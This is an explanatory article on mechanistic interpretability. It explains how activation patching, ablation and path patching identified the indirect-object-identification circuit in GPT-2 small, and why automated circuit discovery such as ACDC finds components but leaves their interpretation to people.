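# Why automatically discovered circuits in large language models remain hard to interpret

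## How a language model is divided into parts and how a part is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models is circuit discovery, in which researchers pick one behaviour and look for the small part of the model that accounts for it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this by hand for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. An automated search returns a list of parts and connections but doesn't explain what those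 parts compute, which people mostly still have to work out themselves.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry as the next token. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

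When the question is why a model prefers one word to another, researchers usually track the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The sum in the denominator is the same for both words, so it cancels, and

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [ P(Mary) / P(John) ].

A logit difference of 0 means the two names are equally probable. A difference of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John", since *e*³ is roughly 20. A part of the model that only makes names in general more likely raises both logits equally, so it does not change the difference.

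Most current language models are transformers, which compute logits from tokens. A transformer first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which contains several attention heads and one MLP block. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Heads and MLP blocks are the model's components.

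An attention head moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to take a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Newer models modify the internals of both components (DeepSeek-V3, for instance, replaces the single MLP block with a mixture of experts), but researchers still divide models into attention and MLP components.

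What makes the division useful is that a component adds its output to the vector it read and overwrites nothing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name residual stream. At the end of the last layer it equals

embedding + the sum of all head outputs + the sum of all MLP outputs.

The model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of this final vector with a fixed vector for that token. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so the logit difference splits into one contribution from the embedding and one from each component. A researcher can then ask how much any single head pushed towards "Mary". The model also rescales the stream before each reading, which complicates this split. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, for a fixed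 input, this step roughly amounts to multiplying every contribution by the same factor.

Probabilities do not split up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This is their main reason for preferring the logit difference.

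Addition also lets any component affect any later one. What a head in the first layer adds is still in the stream when the tenth layer reads it, unless something in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues describe "virtual weights" between any two layers, which are the product of the matrix the earlier layer writes with and the matrix the later layer reads with. These weights measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. But by their count, the first half of a 50-layer model already has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so features have to share directions, which is called superposition.

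### The graph and the circuit

Researchers represent the model as a computational graph. Each component is a node, and an edge runs from it to every later component that could read its output. Even components in distant layers are joined by an edge, because the residual stream connects them directly. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if the embedding and the final output also count as nodes. Many researchers also separate the three inputs of each attention head: the query and the key, which determine the positions it attends to, and the value, which determines the information it moves. This raises the count to 32,491, consistent with the figure of 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues give. Researchers can also choose to make each neuron a node, or to give a head a separate node at every token position, as Wang and colleagues did.

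A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues made this definition testable by associating each circuit with a function, which they compute by disabling all the nodes outside the circuit, running the model and reading the logits. If the logits still favour "Mary", that is evidence for the circuit.

The word "circuit" also has an older sense, in which the nodes are features rather than components. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a model that classifies images. Their features were directions in the model's activations that each stood for something like a curve or a dog's snout, and the edges were the model's actual weights. They found that small curve detectors feed larger ones through positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve, so they could work out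 from the weights how the model detects curves. Each node in such a circuit has already been interpreted, whereas an attention head is a piece of architecture with no meaning assigned in advance. An edge between two heads means only that information passing from one to the other affects the output. Both senses are current (Barez and colleagues allow either kind of node in their definition), but most automated discovery has worked with components.

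### Activation patching

The standard way to test whether a component belongs in a circuit is activation patching. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a given input, and patching replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activations. The next run uses the clean prompt, but with the output of one head at the last position swapped for the saved one. Every later component then computes as usual from the altered stream. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

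| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 12.2 | 14.8 | −2.6 |
| Clean prompt, one head patched | 13.9 | 12.7 | 1.2 |

The patch lowers the logit difference by 1.8, about a third of the 5.6 gap between the two prompts. This reduces "Mary" from 20 times as probable as "John" to about 3 times. If the same swap on another head left the difference at 3.0, the researcher would provisionally leave that head out of the circuit.

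The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the second input largely defines the task. If the corrupted IOI sentence contains a random third name, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one, rather than how it chooses between the two names in the original sentence.

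One can also patch in the other direction, by running the corrupted prompt and inserting a clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the version in the table noising. Noising tests whether the model needs the part to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the part is enough to restore it. The two often give different results. In a circuit Heimersheim and Nanda invented as an example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. But in a run on random words, restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, so denoising finds the neuron and misses the head. Conversely, when two components do the same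 job in parallel and either is enough, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour.

So an unchanged output after a patch is only weak evidence that the relevant information lay elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, makes this inference, and the Nobel example shows how it can fail. Positive results can also mislead, particularly with denoising. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

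Patching a head changes the input of every later component. To test a single edge between a sender and a receiver, researchers use path patching, which changes only the receiver's input. Because the stream is additive, they can simply subtract the sender's clean output from that input and add the sender's corrupted output.

### Three ways to ablate

Patching one head shows whether it has an effect. To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, which requires deciding what counts as "off". Removing a part's information this way is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

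Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets the activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later components may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

They used mean ablation, which replaces the part's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant. They averaged over sentences that used the IOI templates but with three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the information about which name appeared twice. The weakness of this method is that the average may be a value the part never takes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repeats a geometric illustration in which a component's activations all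 lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activation falls.

The third option is to use the part's value on another input. This is the same operation as the patch in the table, applied to many parts at once. Mueller and colleagues cite the argument in its favour that it only sets components to values they would actually take. In some papers, "activation patching" refers to all three options, and "resample ablation" or "interchange intervention" to the third alone. The choice of option matters because variations in method can lead to different interpretations of the same model, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

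### Knowing where and knowing what

Patching the head lowered the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.2, so the head matters on these prompts, but the drop doesn't show what the head does. It might copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. It might detect that "John" has already appeared twice and lower that name's logit. Or it might add nothing about either name and instead affect where a later head attends. All of these could produce a drop of 1.8. The separate logits don't distinguish between these explanations either, since the logit for "Mary" fell and the logit for "John" rose.

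Finding the head is localisation, while interpretation means explaining what each part computes and how the parts together produce the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for a mechanistic explanation. It should identify particular components or features, show how they fit together, predict what happens on new examples, and survive tests by intervention. Patching identifies the components and provides the tools for the intervention tests. Conmy and colleagues were explicit that their program stops there, and that the researcher then forms and tests hypotheses about what each node does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that, three years later, the explaining is still largely manual.

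People usually want to interpret a model so that they can predict how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

Localisation alone has some predictive value. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that do well on sums in digits (median accuracy 87.4%) but much worse on the same sums in English words (36.4%). In each model they located the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums in digits. When a sum in words barely engaged those units, the answer was almost always wrong. Answers were more often right when the units were engaged, but not reliably. The researchers say they cannot infer what the units compute and have no theory of when the relationship should hold.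 In the one model where they compared predictors, the uncertainty of the model's output predicted correctness about as well as engagement of these units for English, and better for Spanish and Italian.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started with a hypothesis, sometimes only a partial one, about the steps of the computation in each of five tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the natural intermediate steps are checking whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers located where the model holds such intermediate results. Given a new input, such as one with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, they inserted its intermediate result into the model's processing of inputs it was known to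 handle correctly, and checked whether the output matched the inserted result. On unfamiliar inputs, this test was a better predictor of whether the model would answer correctly than the model's confidence, or than classifiers trained on its activations without regard to their causal role. Their best method raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier ones. The test requires knowing which intermediate result to look for, and a list of components does not include that information.

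## An interpreted circuit: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

The IOI circuit is the best-known circuit whose parts have been explained. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for choosing "Mary", sorted them into seven classes, and gave each class a role. Researchers still measure automated methods against this result. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, evaluates a new method by how highly the method ranks the 26 heads, which the paper treats as the "Ground Truth". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that the circuit is so familiar that GPT-5 could list many of the heads and their roles from memory, although GPT-5 credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

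The roles themselves came from hypotheses that people formed and then tested with experiments designed for the purpose.

### The task and the three-name prompts

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of everyday places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other name should come. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. The positions that matter most below are the first "John", the second "John", and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word.

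Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so the model also gave substantial probability to words other than the two names.

A model could solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this procedure.

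To test the claim, they needed sentences to which the procedure does not apply. They used three-name sentences such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", in which no name appears twice and there is no single right answer. These sentences supplied the replacement activations for path patching and the averages for mean ablation.

A companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, describes an earlier attempt. The researchers first took their averages over ordinary IOI sentences, and found that ablating the heads that detect the repeated name had little effect. Those averages didn't preserve which name appeared twice, but they did preserve the fact that some name had. The heads looked unimportant because the ablation removed only part of the information they provide.

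### Tracing effects with path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each stage they asked which heads directly affect the part they had just identified, and they introduced path patching to answer that question. To measure the direct effect of one head (the sender) on another part of the model (the receiver), they did the following:

1. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name version, and saved the activations from both runs.
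2. They ran the IOI sentence again with the sender's output replaced by its three-name value. They held every other head at its original output, so that the change could not travel through those heads, and recorded what the receiver would now read.
3. They ran the IOI sentence a final time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computed as usual, and they read off the logit difference.

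The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A large fall in the logit difference means the direct path from sender to receiver matters. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The MLP blocks between sender and receiver are recomputed in the second step, so a change that passes through one of them still counts as a direct effect. An edge between two heads in this circuit may therefore include processing that nobody has examined.

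### Name movers and negative name movers

The first receiver was the output. Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally work against the right answer.

The researchers looked at the attention patterns of the three helpful heads to find out what they do. At the final "to", the heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. Over 500 sentences, the more attention a head placed on a name, the more strongly its output pushed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

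Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names, regardless of where they attend in these sentences. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP block, and multiplied it by the matrix that a head applies to whatever it attends to. Converting the result to logits shows what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They defined a copy score as the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. They called the three heads name mover heads.

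The label needs both kinds of evidence, because a head can have the right attention pattern without contributing to the behaviour. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes such a case in a newer model of about a billion parameters. Ablating the heads that attend like name movers raised that model's accuracy on IOI by 7 percentage points.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of the matrix and repeated the copying test, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model less confident in its predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

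*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it acts when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier components may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. On IOI sentences the predicted word is "Mary", so the same mechanism lowers the logit of the right answer. The original label correctly described what the head does to names in the IOI task, but this account also explains when and why it does so.

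### S-inhibition heads and their two signals

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". They chose which of the name movers' three inputs (query, key and value) to study by reasoning about what each one carried. The value seemed only to carry the name to be copied, and the key at "Mary" probably held little information about the task because the word comes so early in the sentence. They therefore focused on the query, which the name movers compute at the final "to".

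Path patching into that query identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads have since become a test case for automated methods. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), one common method leaves some of them out of small circuits because it gives them low attribution scores.

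The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. The researchers suspected that these heads send the name movers both a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid ("John"), and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid regardless of the name there.

In normal sentences the two signals always agree, so the researchers built altered sentences that separated them. Replacing both names with random ones, while keeping their positions, preserved the position signal and scrambled the token signal. Swapping the first two names, to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", kept the token signal and inverted the position signal. Making Mary the giver inverted both. The researchers then took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of altered sentence and patched them into the original one. The table gives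 the resulting logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". Inverting the token signal alone roughly halved the logit difference. The researchers found that a simple sum fits the six results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

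logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token.

Here each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. By this measure, the position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Patching the heads with activations from three-name sentences could have shown that the heads matter, but would not have separated these two signals.

### Detecting the repeated name

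The position signal is about the first "John", but the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second, so some earlier head must have moved the information there. In path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads, four heads had a clear effect. They form two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the pattern of an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had already described. When a token occurs for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next.

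An induction head relies on earlier heads to do this, because the vector at "went" does not initially encode that "John" came before it. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. These heads attend to the preceding token and copy information about it to the current position, so the researchers called them previous token heads.

To check that these roles were not specific to IOI sentences, the researchers fed the model a sequence of 100 random tokens, repeated once. Of all the model's heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy, and they also raised the logit of the correct next token.

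The circuit includes three weaker heads that act partly through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues labelled head 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads, because their attention was less clear-cut. Head 0.10 attended to earlier copies of a repeated word when the word was a name, but it did not behave as a duplicate token head on random tokens.

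A last experiment traced the position signal to the early duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the sentences instead changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large, so the token signal probably reaches the S-inhibition heads by another route.

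### The sentence, from start to finish

Run forwards, the circuit handles "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as follows:

1. At "went", the previous token heads add information that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads use the information at "went" to attend there. Both add signals that the name has occurred before, together with information about where.
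3. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They bring its position signal to the final position, along with a weaker signal about the name.
4. The name movers compute their queries from the stream at "to", which now contains those signals. They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the output.
5. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer.

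The remaining eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, which mainly matter when the regular name movers are missing. If researchers ablate everything outside the circuit except the MLP blocks, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference.

The same search procedure found the heads at every stage, but each role required a different test. The researchers had to suspect copying before they could define a copy score, and they had to think of position and name as separate signals before they could write sentences that separated the two. They skipped some checks for lack of time, such as examining the weights of the duplicate token heads to see whether these heads compare tokens and copy positions.

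They had also chosen a favourable task. In the companion post they call their approach "streetlight interpretability", because they looked for a behaviour they expected they could explain. IOI appealed to them because it seemed to require a few distinct steps. They suspected that even for IOI, each template uses a slightly different circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that traces circuits one prompt at a time.

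### What the account leaves out

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". When they used path patching on the queries of these heads, they found no head with a significant effect. Several heads affected the keys, but the two main duplicate token heads had opposite effects on the keys and the values. The researchers thought many parts of the model might each contribute a little to this attention, which would make it hard to trace.

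*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) partly explains how head 8.6 works. In the researchers' view, the original circuit gives the heads' roles but not the underlying computations. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into 442,368 small components, each reading one direction in the activations and writing another. In head 8.6, one query component is active on prepositions such as the final "to". It interacts strongly with a key component active on names and pronouns, especially when they occur for the second time. Deleting this pair from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the second "John".

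This is direct evidence about the cause of the attention, but it comes from one head on one sentence. Cao and colleagues also say they do not understand many of the components they found. Their account of name mover 9.6 is too coarse for the task, because they found no component specific to "Mary". The strongest component responds to women in general, making female names more likely and male names less likely. This helps explain the choice between Mary and John, but it would not explain a choice between Mary and another woman.

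The position signal was also not fully explained. Wang and colleagues had found that induction heads, which normally help predict the next token, here carry information about where a name appeared. They guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Adding text at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57, compared with 3.56), so absolute position seemed not to matter.

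*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead that the position signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In layer 5, they found three features that mattered for IOI, all of which were active on repeated names that had earlier stood next to "and".

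Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second name with those from sentences that had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences. When the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, on a scale where zero-ablating those outputs gives 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%. The first result counts against the distance hypothesis, because the distance had changed. The original experiment with a longer opening could not distinguish the two explanations, because it changed neither the distance nor the side of "and". They identified what the signal contains but left open how the model computes the attention patterns that produce it.

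The MLP blocks remain the largest omission. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only they move information between positions. Ablating the first MLP block reversed the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". Ablating any one later block had little effect, but ablating all the later blocks together gave a logit difference of −1.1. Together, these blocks evidently do something essential that the circuit does not explain. The researchers also did not work out the effect of the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before each reading.

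### Prompts that mislead the model

If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an unrelated sentence about the right person, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives her something. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

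The prediction was correct, but the researchers said that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. Even with the circuit, one researcher had needed about an hour of thought to find them. The researchers also did not fully understand why the prompts work. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis had not covered.

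The successes on these prompts are harder to explain than the failures. A procedure that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined similar prompts more closely and found that all 26 heads were still in use, with extra connections from the second "Mary". Head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to "John". Previous token head 2.2 favoured whichever name came first in the sentence, and the model did better when that name was "Mary". The heads' roles carried over to the new prompts better than the three-step procedure did, but the study did not establish how the model selects which repeated name to reject.

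Other failures have no obvious connection to the circuit. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one ordering of the original templates. The model did well on average but failed on some names, including Lisa. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that it failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 prompts with other objects. Their stricter test required the first word the model produced to be the right name, so these failures don't necessarily mean that it chose the wrong person. A feature associated with cryptographic keys in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, was active on most of the failures, but removing it did not restore the right answers.

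None of the roles in the circuit involves the object being given. In the comments under their companion post, Wang and colleagues suggested that the object should matter, since someone might give a bone to a dog. They expected components outside the circuit to bring in the object's meaning.

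## What automated circuit discovery computes and what it leaves to people

To automate the kind of search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand, Conmy and colleagues first looked at how several teams had found circuits, and described a workflow those teams had in common:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model, which fixes the nodes and edges of the computational graph.
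3. Patch repeatedly, removing as many nodes and edges as possible while the behaviour survives.

One of their examples is a behaviour called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so nearly every ending is valid.

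Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), carries out only the third step. People still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the graph, and they interpret the result. Later programs divide the work the same way. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to do the pruning, and states that the agent automates the search but not the interpretation.

Automation also changes the order of the work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two procedures. Researchers working by hand go back and forth between patching components, interpreting them and evaluating the result, whereas automated methods score the edges, select some and evaluate the selection. An automated search treats every edge alike, without the kind of hunch that led Wang and colleagues to the name movers' queries.

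### ACDC line by line

ACDC needs a graph, a set of prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a threshold, written τ. It compares the circuit with the full model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token:

D = Σ P(t) · log [ P(t) / Q(t) ], summed over every token t in the vocabulary,

where P is the full model's probability and Q is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike the logit difference, it doesn't require anyone to name a right and a wrong answer. The program then runs as follows:

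1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node and one of the edges leading into it. Remove that edge provisionally, by giving the receiver the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted too.
4. Run the model on the prompts and compute the average divergence from the full model.
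5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ since before this removal, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
6. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, and then move on to the next node. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. But τ limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, not the total rise. With τ at 0.01, a hundred deletions could in principle raise the divergence by almost 1.

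The program also never restores an edge it has deleted, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. Conmy and colleagues saw this in one of their experiments.

### Two edges that do the same job

Suppose heads A and B both send a later head C the information that "John" has appeared twice, and C needs to hear it from only one of them. Corrupting either edge alone raises the divergence by 0.01. Corrupting both raises it by 0.90. With a threshold of 0.05, and A's edge first in the order, ACDC does this:

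| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | delete |
| B → C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 | keep |

If the program had visited B's edge first, it would have deleted that edge and kept A's. The final divergence is 0.01 either way, so a reader can't tell from the score that the choice was arbitrary. Deleting B → C from the intact model changes almost nothing, because A's edge is still there, but someone reading the list would conclude that C depends on B and that A plays no part.

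A threshold below 0.01 would keep both edges, but it would also keep every other edge in the model with an effect that small.

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a one-layer transformer they built for the purpose. Its two heads each output 1, and its MLP block computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, which makes the block an OR gate. ACDC kept one of the two heads' edges and pruned the other.

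*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to three ways in which edges can combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and at an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. Chen and colleagues show that noising, the kind of patching ACDC uses, recovers all the edges into AND and ADDER gates but not all those into OR gates. They also show that the smallest circuit able to reproduce the model's output contains only one edge from each OR gate. A search for a small, accurate circuit should therefore drop the other edges, which is a mistake only if the aim is to describe the model. To recover the missing edges and label the gates, they combine noising with denoising. The labels show how the inputs combine, but not what information they carry.

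### What ACDC recovered

In the best-known result, for the Greater-Than task, ACDC's developers report that it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and that the circuit included all five types of component in the hand-made one. This is strong evidence that ACDC can discard irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that it finds every relevant one, since the hand-made circuit has 262 edges in the version the developers used for comparison.

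One run on IOI returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run took eight minutes on a single graphics processor, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The IOI run left out the negative name movers, the heads that lower the logit of the right answer. With logit difference as the metric, removing such a head looks like an improvement, and ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold. With KL divergence, their removal counts as a change, but ACDC found them only with a threshold of about 0.004, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained several heads absent from the hand-made circuit.

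The results also depended heavily on the metric and on what replaced the removed activations. To compare settings, the researchers varied the threshold and recorded how many edges of the hand-made circuit ACDC found and how many other edges it included. They summarised the trade-off as the area under a curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They joined the points on each curve pessimistically, which lowers the figures somewhat. In Docstring, the first task below, the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

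| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the Greater-Than task's own metric. That setting's overall score across all thresholds was 0.461, so choosing a good threshold evidently mattered a great deal.

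Replacing activations with zeros worked worse than replacing them with corrupted activations in all three language tasks, but better in two small transformers compiled from known programs. On those transformers, ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations and a perfect 1.000 on both with zeros. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to tune these settings against.

The hand-made circuits are themselves a doubtful standard. Conmy and colleagues expect them to contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Some of the circuits' edges were never tested individually. To get an edge list for IOI, the researchers took the published diagram, which links classes of heads, and joined every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges.

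The docstring task shows that agreement with a hand-made circuit can be misleading. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely matched the 37-edge one made by hand, but with everything else ablated, both usually favoured a wrong argument name. The average logit difference in favour of the right name was 0.48 for the full model, −1.7 for the automated circuit and −1.6 for the hand-made one. Disagreements are just as hard to interpret. ACDC omitted two heads that people had included, and these turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used.

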